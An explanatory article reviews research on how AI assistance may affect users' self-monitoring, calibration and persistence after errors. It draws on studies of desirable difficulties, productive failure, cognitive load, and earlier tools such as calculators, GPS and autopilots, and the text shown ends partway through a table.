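# Long-term effects of AI assistance on users' metacognition and error tolerance

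## What are metacognition and error tolerance?

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, which includes checking whether an answer is right and noticing when it isn't. Error tolerance is the willingness to carry on with a hard problem after getting it wrong. Psychologists study it under several names, including failure tolerance and error orientation. Research on both began decades before chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists and education researchers have now begun to ask how people are affected by regularly using these systems, which can draft an essay, work through a proof or debug a program on request. One worry is that users may lose particular skills, such as outlining an essay, if they never practice them. A broader worry is that they may lose the habits of checking their work and persisting after mistakes, which every skill depends on.

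### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell brought the word "metacognition" into general use in the 1970s. In *Metamemory* (1990), Nelson and Narens split mental work into two levels, a scheme that much later work builds on. At the object level, a person reads, calculates and remembers. The meta-level holds a running model of how that work is going. They compare the flow of information between the levels to a telephone handset, where monitoring is like listening and control is like speaking.

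Suppose a student rereads a proof after writing the last line and feels uneasy about the fourth step, which divides by a quantity that might be zero. That unease is monitoring. Going back to repair the step is control, and so is deciding that the proof is finished. Without the unease, the student stops and leaves the step unrepaired. Self-questioning is deliberate monitoring, in which people ask themselves whether they understand, whether the answer is right and what they have missed. The hoped-for result is error detection, which means noticing that an answer is wrong.

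People can badly misjudge when they have studied enough. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item for as long as they needed to be sure of getting everything right on a coming test, but they recalled only 49%. This is probably because people who have just read an item still have it in short-term memory and mistake that for having learned it. Ease can also mislead people when they reason. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry, people who reason in a hurry overlook relevant points, and the fluency of their answers gives them the illusion of being correct.

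### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of their own performance matches their actual performance. If a student answers 20 questions and thinks 17 are right, but only 13 are, the student has overestimated by 4 questions, or 20 percentage points. Researchers call this difference a bias score, which *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring* defines as estimated minus actual performance. A score near zero means good calibration, and a negative score means underconfidence.

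Resolution, which is separate from calibration, means being surer of one's right answers than of one's wrong ones. A student who gets 13 of 20 questions right and gives every answer a 65% chance of being right has perfect calibration but no resolution, because the right and wrong answers all have the same rating. Another student might feel 95% sure of each of the 13 right answers and 65% sure of each of the 7 wrong ones. Those ratings add up to about 17 expected right answers, so this student is overconfident by about 4 but has perfect resolution. If both students have five minutes left to check their work, the second is much better off, because the answers that student is less sure of are the seven wrong ones.

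Two common measures quantify this, and *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses both. The simpler one subtracts average confidence on wrong answers from average confidence on right ones, which gives 30 points for the overconfident student and zero for the other. The Goodman–Kruskal gamma pairs every right answer with every wrong one, which here makes 13 × 7 = 91 pairs. If C is the number of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, and D the number in which the wrong one did, gamma is (C − D)/(C + D). The overconfident student scores the maximum of 1. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that correlations of this kind also reflect how people tend to use a confidence scale. They review alternatives from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily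 they answer "yes". The title of the survey paper suggests that asking people in a questionnaire how well they monitor themselves is riskier still.

AI complicates calibration because it changes the performance that people are estimating. A student who always predicts a score of 17 looks overconfident when scoring 13 alone and perfectly calibrated when scoring 17 with a chatbot, even though the student's self-knowledge hasn't improved. In *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, Maier (2026) points out that users may also take the quality of a joint product as a cue to their own competence. A person can judge an essay accurately and still misjudge how well they could have written it alone.

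### Error tolerance and persistence

Error tolerance is the willingness to make mistakes, to stay with a task after making them and to learn from them. No single standard test measures all of this. The School Failure Tolerance measure, which *(Re)Examining academic risk taking* (2022) used with undergraduates, has separate parts for feelings, preferred difficulty and action. Rybowiak, Garst and colleagues (1999) developed eight scales for working life in *Error Orientation Questionnaire (EOQ)*. These include scales for learning from errors, risking errors, covering them up, and "error strain", the distress that errors cause. *Autonomy and engagement in self-managing organizations* gives sample items, including "Mistakes assist me to improve my work" for learning from errors and "I am often afraid of making mistakes" for error strain.

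In a sample of 478 people from Dresden, Rybowiak and colleagues found almost no relation between their scales for strain (dread of making mistakes) and learning from mistakes. The correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no relation and −1 or 1 a perfect one. Strain did correlate with covering up errors, at 0.31. So if AI made its users more or less comfortable with being wrong, that alone would be poor evidence about how much they learn from their mistakes.

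Error tolerance is different from accepting an AI's mistakes. A user who lets a chatbot's invented reference pass shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Someone with high error tolerance may cheerfully start over after their own mistake and still check a chatbot's answer line by line.

Persistence, which means continuing with a hard task when one could stop, is the easiest part of error tolerance to observe. Tulis and Dresel (2024), in *Effects on and consequences of responses to errors*, gave 195 German students a 50-minute lesson on research methods, with a quiz after each of its four sections. Students who made errors could repeat the section up to twice, and persistence was the share of these possible retries that they took. Before the lesson, one group read a booklet that described errors as harmful to learning, while a control group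 read about fire safety. Students who read that errors were harmful retried less. The gap was widest after the second section, when 21% of them retried, compared with 38% of the control group. A booklet that praised errors had no detectable effect on persistence, and all the groups learned about the same amount.

Studies often report a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. When Tulis and Dresel's students rated on a six-point scale how actively they had worked on their errors, the control group averaged 4.08 and the warned group 3.73. Dividing the difference of 0.35 by the spread of about 0.84 gives a d of about 0.4. In a second, much smaller experiment, students persisted more when messages straight after an error encouraged them to stay motivated, with a d of more than 1. That would be a very large effect,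 but with 14 to 16 students per group its exact size is unreliable. The extra persistence again led to no measurable gain in knowledge.

Other experiments count how many questions people skip, which is easy to measure but harder to interpret. A student may skip a question because they have become discouraged, or because they have correctly judged that it is beyond them and their time is better spent elsewhere, which is good control. If the experiment pays a flat fee, people may skip just to save effort. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (Fan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Ferguson and colleagues in which people with internet access volunteered fewer answers of their own but were right more often when they did answer. A count of skipped questions would make them look less persistent, when they may only have become more selective.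 Time on task has the opposite weakness, since someone who is hopelessly stuck also spends a long time on a question.

### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce mental work. The standard account, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), gives everyday examples such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. It treats the decision to offload as metacognitive. People come to a task with beliefs, formed by experience, about their own ability and about the tool. They compare the two for that task and choose whether to do the work themselves or hand it over. The result then informs their next decision.

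Experiments on memory fit this account fairly well. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, people learned word pairs and could save some of them on a computer. They saved the hardest ones, and their confidence in their memory predicted whether they later used the saved copy. Beliefs about the tool also matter. *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* cites work by Weis and Wiese in which people offloaded less when they thought a device was unreliable.

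People who misjudge their own ability can make poor choices about when to use help. Suppose an item recalled from memory earns 10 points, and an item recalled with a reminder that never fails earns 6. Someone who remembers 70% of items unaided would average 7 points an item, so they should rely on memory. If they believe they remember only half, they expect 5 points and take the reminder. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) uses this kind of trade-off, and reports that earlier research found systematic biases in such choices, related to people's misjudgements of their own ability.

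The choice that earns the most points may still be wrong for a person who wants to remember the material. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* found that offloading improved immediate performance but weakened later memory. In one experiment, people who knew a memory test was coming offloaded less and remembered more, but in the next, telling people about the test did not change how much they offloaded.

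### Metacognitive offloading

Risko and Gilbert assume that people weigh whether to offload a task. Fan and colleagues argue that people often don't do this with generative AI, because the same chatbot that writes the essay can also plan it, choose the method and evaluate the result. They use the term metacognitive offloading for when a learner delegates or bypasses planning, monitoring and evaluation, whether deliberately or without noticing.

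They describe several ways this happens. Sometimes learners never start evaluating the work, because the task seems too hard or not worth the trouble (a literature review the night before a deadline, which the teacher may not grade) or because it is so new that they don't know what good work would look like. Sometimes they hand the evaluation over, for instance by asking the chatbot to assess a draft and accepting its verdict. Feedback can also mislead them. After a series of polished but shallow answers, learners may stop outlining and cross-checking, and may credit the polish to their own ability, which makes them more likely to hand over the evaluation again.

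The last of these routes stretches the concept of metacognitive offloading, because a learner who evaluates the work but is fooled by its fluency has a calibration problem and hasn't handed the evaluation to anyone. A reminder to check won't help this learner, who already checks but does it badly. The signs that Fan and colleagues propose for recognising metacognitive offloading are also somewhat circular. They include weak performance without the AI, which is also the harm that offloading is supposed to explain. A convincing test would have to measure checking and unaided performance separately.

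Fan and colleagues accept that offloading a routine, low-stakes job can be a sensible use of effort. They are concerned about settings where people need to become or stay competent themselves. There they propose "metacognitive onloading", which means arranging the work so that learners do the judging themselves. A student might write a plan before prompting the AI, compare its output with a marking scheme, and then explain the argument without the AI. These supports should fade as learners begin to do these things without being told to.

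### Performance, learning and time

All of this depends on the distinction between performance, which is how well a person does a task at the time, and learning, which is a durable change in what they can do without help. Fan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which can take someone safely to their destination even if they barely know how to drive. Their SYNC model (short for "Synergetic Notion of Human-AI Skills and Knowledge Construction") puts performance and learning on separate axes and names four combinations. "Floundering" is low on both. "Effortful learning" combines high learning with modest performance, and includes desirable difficulties, which are conditions that make practice harder but improve later memory. "Autopilot performance" combines high performance with little learning, and "synergetic mastery" is high on both. Fan and colleagues suspect that people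 reach mastery more reliably through effortful learning than through autopilot, but they present that path as mainly hypothetical.

Claims about what AI does to its users also differ in time scale. Some concern behaviour during help. For example, a student may check fewer steps of a proof while using a chatbot, but go back to checking as usual once it is closed. A carry-over effect is a change in unaided behaviour soon after the help ends, and it may be gone by the next morning. The student would show one by working alone on the next exercise and still checking fewer steps than classmates who never had the chatbot. A lasting effect remains after weeks or more without the AI. Following daily users for two years does not by itself reveal a lasting effect, because they are still using the tool.

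A lasting gap in test scores between AI users and non-users does not by itself show a change in metacognition or error tolerance. A student who relied on AI throughout a term of algebra and does badly on a test two months later may never have learned the algebra. The student's habit of checking their work and patience with hard problems may be unchanged. To find out, a researcher would have to observe these directly, preferably on material that AI users and non-users know equally well.

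## Why do difficulty and mistakes help people learn?

Psychologists had reasons to worry about easy help long before chatbots existed. In many experiments, people who practice in slower, more error-prone ways score lower on the day but remember more a week later. If the same holds for homework, an AI that makes exercises go smoothly could leave students knowing less. Other researchers disagree, at least about beginners. They have a good deal of evidence that beginners learn best when someone first shows them exactly what to do.

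### Storage and retrieval strength

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explain the first pattern by proposing that every memory has two strengths. *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) defines storage strength as how well someone has learned an item, meaning how richly it connects to related things in memory. Retrieval strength is how easily the item comes to mind right now. A traveller's hotel room number has high retrieval strength and low storage strength, since the traveller recalls it easily this week but will have forgotten it next month. A childhood friend's surname may have high storage strength and low retrieval strength.

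How well someone performs at a given moment depends only on retrieval strength. Storage strength affects later performance by slowing forgetting and speeding up relearning. Reviewing an item raises both, but it adds more retrieval strength when storage strength is high and less storage strength when retrieval strength is high. Rereading a page right after finishing it therefore does little lasting good, because the material is still easy to recall. Rereading it three days later does more. On this account, a little forgetting is useful because it lets the next review build more storage strength.

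The theory predicts the direction of effects but not their size. For example, it can't be used to work out how many days to wait. Researchers also can't observe storage strength directly, so they infer it from how fast people forget or relearn. The case that difficulty and mistakes help people learn therefore depends mostly on experiments.

### Desirable difficulties

Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for a condition that slows practice but improves later memory or transfer. The best-established example is spacing, or spreading study sessions over days instead of packing them into one sitting. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) calls spacing one of the most general and robust effects in the history of research on learning. Cramming can produce a good exam score the next morning, but students later remember little of what they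 recalled in the exam.

Mixing topics, or interleaving, can have a large effect too. In one experiment they describe, people learned formulas for the volumes of solids such as a truncated cone. Some practiced one kind of solid at a time, and others practiced the kinds mixed together. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the other group 20%. One explanation is that mixing makes learners notice how the problems differ. Another is that they have to recall the method each time, whereas someone doing ten cones in a row can keep the same formula in mind.

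Practicing variations of a task can even prepare people for a test better than practicing the tested task itself. In one experiment, children aged eight and twelve threw beanbags at a target on the floor, with their view blocked at each throw. Half always threw the same distance, while the other half threw at nearer and farther targets. On a later test at the first group's distance, the second group did better, even though they had never practiced at that distance.

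The difficulty most relevant to AI is generation, which means producing an answer instead of reading it. Bjork and Bjork warned in 2011 that people who look up an answer they could have worked out "rob" themselves of "a powerful learning opportunity". The warning doesn't cover students who couldn't have worked out the answer themselves.

### The testing effect

Recalling something is a form of generation, so a test can help people learn as well as measure what they know. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without being told what they had missed. They took a final test five minutes, two days or a week later. The table shows the share of each passage's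 ideas that they recalled.

| Delay before the final test | Read twice | Read once, then recalled once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it (d of about 0.5), but they remembered less after a week (d of about 0.8). Extra exposure can't explain the later advantage of recall, because rereading exposed students to more of the material. When students wrote down what they recalled, they remembered only about 70% of the passage.

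If Roediger and Karpicke had given only the five-minute test, their results would have favoured rereading. Similarly, any experiment that measures what people know just after they have used an AI can miss harm that appears only later.

### Productive failure

The learning scientist Manu Kapur goes further and has students attempt problems they can't yet solve. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes the method. Students first get a problem that calls for a concept nobody has taught them. They try several approaches using what they already know, and usually none fully works. The teacher then compares the students' attempts, discusses what each one captures and misses, and teaches the standard solution. Finally, the students practice it.

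Kapur tried this in 2012 with 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore. One set of classes spent 40 minutes trying to invent a formula for how consistent a football striker is, using the goals that three fictional strikers scored in each of 20 seasons. All three average 14 goals, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19. A student who tries the average, or the gap between best and worst, gets the same number for every player and can see without a teacher's help that the formula fails. The standard deviation does separate the players. It is calculated by squaring each season's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The result is about 2.4 goals for the most consistent striker and 3.4 for the least.

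No group found that formula, though the groups made an average of six attempts each. In the comparison classes, the same teacher first explained the concept through worked examples, then gave students the football problem. Both sets of classes had four 50-minute lessons. On a test the day after, students who had struggled with the problem first did better on questions about why the formula has the form it does and on problems that required them to adapt it. They were no worse at calculating a standard deviation.

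Kapur assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between the classes may account for some of the gap, and a next-day test can't show whether the effect lasts. Students who produced more attempts also learned more, but this may be because stronger students produce more attempts. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur, as reported by Kapur and Roll, provides better evidence. It pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried problems before instruction did better on conceptual understanding and transfer than those who had instruction first (d = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). An effect of that size would put the average student who tried first ahead of about 64% of those who had instruction first. Where teaching followed Kapur's design principles more closely, the effect was as large as d = 0.58.

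The method gave no advantage for carrying out procedures, and older students gained more than younger ones. Most of the evidence comes from science and mathematics, and the method has done less well at teaching general skills. Kapur and Roll recommend using it for only three to five key ideas a semester, with problems that usually take two or three rounds to develop. A student who spends two hours alone on a badly chosen problem and never gets an explanation does not get the benefit.

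### Learning from errors

Being sure of a wrong answer can help a person learn the right one. Suppose two students say that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, but one is certain and the other is guessing. After both read that it is Ankara, the certain student is more likely to remember the correction. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. One explanation is that people pay more attention to feedback that surprises them. According to *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018), most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies with trivia questions. The effect also depends on feedback, because a confident error persists if nobody corrects it.

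Error management training, a method used with adults, gives errors a larger role. A trainer explains the basics of a computer program and then sets hard tasks without saying how to do them. The trainer tells people to expect mistakes, repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" and doesn't help when they make one. Comparison groups usually follow step-by-step instructions designed to prevent mistakes. In *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, Keith and Frese pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found an average advantage for error training of d = 0.44. The advantage was larger for performance after the training (0.56), and larger still for tasks unlike those people had practiced (0.80).

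Those averages include some studies in which error management training did considerably worse than the alternative. In one study that Keith and Frese include, people learning electronic search did much better with step-by-step training (d = −0.75), and in another, people learning a decision-making task did better when told to avoid errors (d = −0.50). This may be partly because learners without a trainer's corrections need to be able to see their mistakes from the task itself. In Keith's dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, the average effect was 0.57 for tasks with clear feedback. A word processor gives clear feedback, because a table with the wrong number of columns looks wrong, but an invented reference in an essay can look just like a real one.

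In an earlier experiment, reported in *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, Keith and Frese taught 55 students a computer program and recorded what they said aloud as they worked. Students in error training did better on new tasks afterwards (d = 0.75). They also used more metacognition, planning and monitoring their work, and controlled their frustration and worry better. These two differences statistically accounted for their better performance. If that is right, working through mistakes gives people practice in both metacognition and error tolerance. The sample was small, though, and the researchers did not manipulate emotion control separately, so it may accompany good learning without causing it.

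Other evidence favours preventing mistakes. The meta-analyses in *Investigating the Impact of Training on Transfer* found small to moderate benefits from error prevention and scaffolding (temporary support for a learner), but no benefit from exploratory learning. Unlike error management training, however, exploratory learning doesn't tell people what to do with their mistakes. In a study by Heimbeck and colleagues that Keith and Frese describe, people did better only when they had both the chance to make errors and explicit encouragement to learn from them. Encouragement alone may not be enough, since Tulis and Dresel's booklet praising errors had no detectable effect on students' persistence.

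### The illusion of fluency

Students often avoid difficulty that would help them learn, because good performance during practice feels like learning. Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment shows how wrong this feeling can be. One group of students read a passage over four study periods, about 14 times in total. Another group read it for one period, about three times, and then spent three periods writing down what they could remember. Both groups rated how well they expected to remember the passage in a week on a seven-point scale. The rereaders averaged 4.8 and the self-testers 4.0, but a week later the rereaders recalled 40% of the passage and the self-testers 61%.

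In the Bjorks' terms, the rereaders mistook high retrieval strength for high storage strength. People learning to recognize the styles of 12 painters made a similar mistake. Most learned better when the painters' works were mixed together, yet after the test most said that seeing one painter at a time had worked better. Difficulty can also help people judge their own learning more accurately. In an experiment on keystroke patterns, people who had practiced the patterns mixed together predicted their next-day performance quite closely, while those who had practiced one at a time were markedly overconfident.

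Experience doesn't reliably correct the mistake. Students notice at once that rereading is easy, but they forget the material later, when they may blame the exam or a bad memory. They can also point out that their usual methods have got them this far. Bjork and Bjork admit that they neglected motivation and somewhat naively assumed people would adopt difficult methods once shown the benefits. Students have to put in extra effort and accept worse scores weeks before they see those benefits.

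A student who asks a chatbot instead of struggling with a problem may find the explanation easy to follow and take that ease as a sign that they can solve the next problem alone. Trying a problem without the chatbot would be a better test. Bjork and Bjork count identifying what a person hasn't understood among the benefits of self-testing. Someone who never attempts an answer misses that information as well as the practice.

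### Worked examples and cognitive load

Psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory is based on the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. A beginner solving an unfamiliar equation has to keep track of the goal, the current line and several possible moves, which can leave little capacity for learning the general method. A worked example shows the problem with every step of its solution, so the beginner can focus on why each step follows instead of searching for the next one.

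Greg Ashman and colleagues (2020) cite several kinds of evidence that novices learn more from full guidance than from partial guidance or none, including randomised trials of worked examples and research on what effective teachers do. They also cite an international survey in which students who said their lessons were less teacher-directed scored lower in mathematics and science. The survey is weaker evidence than the trials because schools may already teach struggling students differently.

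Worked examples also show a limit of the testing effect. *Testing After Worked Example Study Does Not Enhance Delayed Problem-Solving Performance* (van Gog, Kester and colleagues, 2015) compared people who studied worked examples and then tested themselves with people who studied more examples instead. In the first of four experiments, with 120 participants, neither solving a similar problem nor recalling the example improved later problem solving more than further study did. Recalling a passage about sea otters and learning a method for solving problems may depend on practice in different ways. This matters for AI because students often use it for problems that require a method more than a set of facts.

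Chen and Kalyuga (2019), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, suggest that whether to explain first or start with problem solving may depend on the material. One factor is element interactivity, or how many parts a learner has to consider at once. Foreign vocabulary has little of it because a student can learn each word separately, while an equation has more because changing one side means changing the other. Cognitive load theory implies that explaining first should help more as element interactivity rises and less as the learner gains knowledge.

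The two camps agree that beginners should not be left stuck. Bjork and Bjork say that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the knowledge to overcome it. Kapur and Roll want problems on which students can make gradual progress, and they insist that instruction must follow. The camps disagree about whether a beginner should attempt a problem before seeing the solution. The answer probably depends largely on what the beginner already knows. Kapur's students had learned about averages and graphs, so they had something to try.

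### The assistance dilemma

Too much help can take away the work that produces learning, and too little can leave a student repeating the same mistake. Koedinger and Aleven called this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. The right amount of help depends on the student's state, which changes from minute to minute.

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, studied this dilemma in 1,260 sessions in which chemistry students planned solutions with an AI tutor that would not solve the problem for them. They counted a student as stuck after a conceptual error, an expression of uncertainty or a request for help. Each further turn stuck lowered the odds of a fully correct next answer by about 13%. The longer a student stayed stuck, the less the tutor's questions helped and the more it helped to address the student's error.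 After a scripted question failed, students recovered on the next turn 28% of the time if the tutor repeated the question and 40% of the time if the tutor addressed the error.

These are correlations from ordinary use, so the tutor may have repeated questions more often in harder situations, and a correct next answer doesn't necessarily show learning. But the pattern fits what Bjork and Bjork say about difficulty that a learner can't overcome. Students who left early had often gone through repeated questions about concepts without ever reaching the calculation.

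### Predictions for AI help

The two camps differ most over an AI that gives a full solution before the student has tried the problem. If the student could have produced the answer, the Bjorks' theory predicts that they will do well now but remember less later. Work on productive failure predicts weaker understanding, because the student never finds out what a simpler method gets wrong. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, use the term "unproductive success" for reaching a right answer without understanding it. Under cognitive load theory, the same solution can serve a beginner as a worked example and may teach more than a failed attempt would. This applies only if the solution is correct and the student studies its steps to solve later problems alone, rather than just copying the answer into an assignment.

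In the Bjorks' view, a good hint turns an impossible problem into a hard one, so the student still has to generate the answer. According to cognitive load theory, however, a string of vague hints can keep a beginner searching for a solution that a complete example would have provided. In Kapur's method, students make their first attempt without explicit guidance, and an early hint would cut short the exploration that the method relies on. This suggests that AI tutors that withhold answers could help some students and frustrate others.

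Correcting students after they attempt an answer has the broadest support. Because they have already committed to an answer, the correction can surprise them, and they can compare the explanation with what they wrote or said. In Rotter and colleagues' laboratory study of 105 students, some could use an AI during a reading task only when an automated system allowed it. They scored higher on a later test, and judged their own performance more accurately, than students with unrestricted access.

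Even well-timed corrections could weaken error detection, however. People in error management training have to notice that something has gone wrong and work out why, because nobody tells them. A student whose AI immediately flags every mistake may learn the right answer but get no practice at finding mistakes. It may be better to correct the work after the student has had a chance to check it.

Finding errors may also depend on knowing the material. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) argues that university mathematics students may struggle to find the error in a derivation if they have never learned to construct one like it. Osano proposes that students build a skill before delegating it to AI, and delegate only as much as they can check independently. Osano leaves open whether people must build a skill before they can check work that relies on it, or whether this only reflects how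 universities have taught mathematics so far.

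## What did earlier tools do to their users' skills?

People have used calculators, search engines, satellite navigation and autopilots for decades to do mental work they once did themselves. These tools provide the closest evidence we have on the long-term effects of handing over thinking, although researchers have rarely followed the same users for long. The results differ considerably between tools. Schoolchildren who used calculators in class mostly kept their arithmetic skills, while airline pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated planes made serious mistakes when they had to navigate without the automation.

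### Calculators

When American students did badly in an international mathematics test in the 1990s, researchers already had a lot of evidence about calculators, and most of it suggested that they did not harm students' math skills. Many people still blamed calculators for the results. A contributor to a National Council of Teachers of Mathematics publication described calls for a "back to basics" approach that would ban calculators from elementary schools.

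In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculator use in schools. In most grades, average students who used calculators in their lessons ended up better at both calculation and problem solving, even though in many of the studies they could not use calculators on the final test. The exception was fourth grade, where average students with calculators did slightly worse at calculation. This may be because children of nine or ten are often still learning written multiplication and division.

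*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 later studies. When students could use calculators in the test, those who had learned with them did better at every grade and ability level. This is weak evidence about unaided skill, since a calculator helps anyone with arithmetic. On paper-and-pencil tests, which are more informative, calculator use had improved the calculation of weaker students in all grades and of average high school students. It had no effect on the calculation of the strongest students, or of average students up to eighth grade. Problem solving improved in all grades, and students who used calculators liked mathematics more.

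These studies added calculators to traditional teaching, so students presumably still learned the written methods. Students who had never learned them might have done much worse. Ellington also found too little data to conclude whether skills lasted after a delay, and none that could show whether they transferred to new material. Calculators in class therefore seem fairly safe for children who are also learning arithmetic, but the studies can't show how twenty years of calculator use affects an adult's ability to do long division.

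### Search engines

In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported that people remembered information less well when they expected to be able to look it up later, but were better at remembering where to find it. The finding became known as the Google effect.

Another experiment in the same paper tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. People answered hard or easy trivia questions, then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to identify each word's colour. If someone already has Google in mind, the word "Google" should distract them and slow their response. Sparrow and colleagues found this slowing, especially after hard questions. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that the replication used outdated words and changed a memory task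 that people did at the same time.

In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, Hesselmann (2020) tried to address these objections by using newer words such as "WhatsApp" and restoring the original memory task. After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words. The data were about five times as likely if hard questions did not cause a Google Stroop effect as if they did.

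Camerer and colleagues' failed 2018 replication covered only the colour-naming experiment, which doesn't test memory for facts. The Hechinger Report mistakenly took it to mean that researchers couldn't reproduce the Google effect in "similar memory experiments". The memory finding has held up better. Later experiments again found that people remembered less of what a computer had saved, but only if practice had shown them that the saving worked, as Risko and Gilbert's account of offloading would predict. Saving one file before studying another also helped people remember the second file. These experiments all show people choosing what to remember over a short period, so they don't show that years of searching weaken memory in general.

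Searching online can also distort people's idea of what they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, ran nine experiments in which some people looked up explanations online and then rated how well they could explain unrelated things. They rated themselves higher than people who hadn't searched, even when both groups had spent the same time on the same content, and even when the search had turned up nothing useful. The searchers were not more confident about everything, however. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the effect again in four experiments, where searchers rated themselves higher than people who had read the same explanations without searching.

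This is a calibration error, and it is the search finding most relevant to the worry about AI and metacognition. People rated themselves soon after searching, so the experiments show a short-term effect but not whether frequent searchers overestimate their own knowledge for years.

### Satellite navigation

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for effects of GPS use over years. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes. In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and other landmarks in the distance. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair held an object. Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently. A driver who had memorised "go left at the pyramids" would go wrong, while one who had learned where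 the object lay among the landmarks could still find it.

Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs and drew slightly poorer maps of a second maze. Both correlations were −0.22, so GPS experience accounted for only about 5% of the differences between drivers.

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back, but they had not planned a follow-up and only 13 people came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing maps (a correlation of −0.52) and on the second trial with the new pairs (−0.68). That second trial partly measures whether people learn from their mistakes on the first, so it has some bearing on error tolerance. But with only 13 people, the confidence interval for the larger correlation runs from nearly perfect (−0.91) to almost nothing (−0.10). That correlation was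 also one of 22 between GPS use and change in performance, seven of which were statistically significant. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions.

They still think GPS probably caused the decline, because heavier users didn't rate their own sense of direction as worse. If poor navigators had turned to GPS for help, they would probably have known they were poor navigators. But the drivers' ratings were a bad guide to their ability. The ratings had no relation to performance in one maze, and in the other, drivers who rated themselves higher learned faster but then made more errors with the new pairs.

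Larger studies have found weaker and more mixed results. Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability* and pooled the data from 18. GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of the environment (−0.18) and a poorer self-rated sense of direction (−0.25), but had no clear link with wayfinding (choosing and following a route). They rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS linked heavier use to poorer knowledge of the environment. Of the six experiments that had people navigate with GPS, two found better knowledge, two found worse and two found no difference.

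This split may arise because poor navigators choose to use GPS more. But the experiments can't rule out long-term harm, because they tested what people learned about a particular place, not the effects of years of use. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested 822 Americans with a navigation game and found no significant link between reliance on GPS and wayfinding. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, older drivers who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on navigation tests. These drivers may have developed their skills before GPS became common, in which case their results are a poor guide to how it affects people who have had it since childhood.

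### Autopilots

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job and the least preparation for it. Engineers automate the routine work and expect a human operator to take over when something unexpected happens. By then the operator may not have practiced for a long time, but must act quickly. Watching the machine is poor practice, because people find it hard to stay attentive when almost nothing goes wrong. Bainbridge also pointed out that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

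In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, switched off. They still flew well by hand. While approaching the airport area, they almost never strayed off course when flying by hand. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference small enough to be chance.

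The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon, which none of them had practiced recently, instead of using the flight computer. Only one avoided a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning a landing. Most could still operate the beacon equipment. They made the serious errors when they didn't consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. These steps resemble the monitoring and control that Nelson and Narens describe, although the pilots were tracking an aircraft, not their own thinking.

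Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that normally warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The table shows how many pilots responded in each way.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
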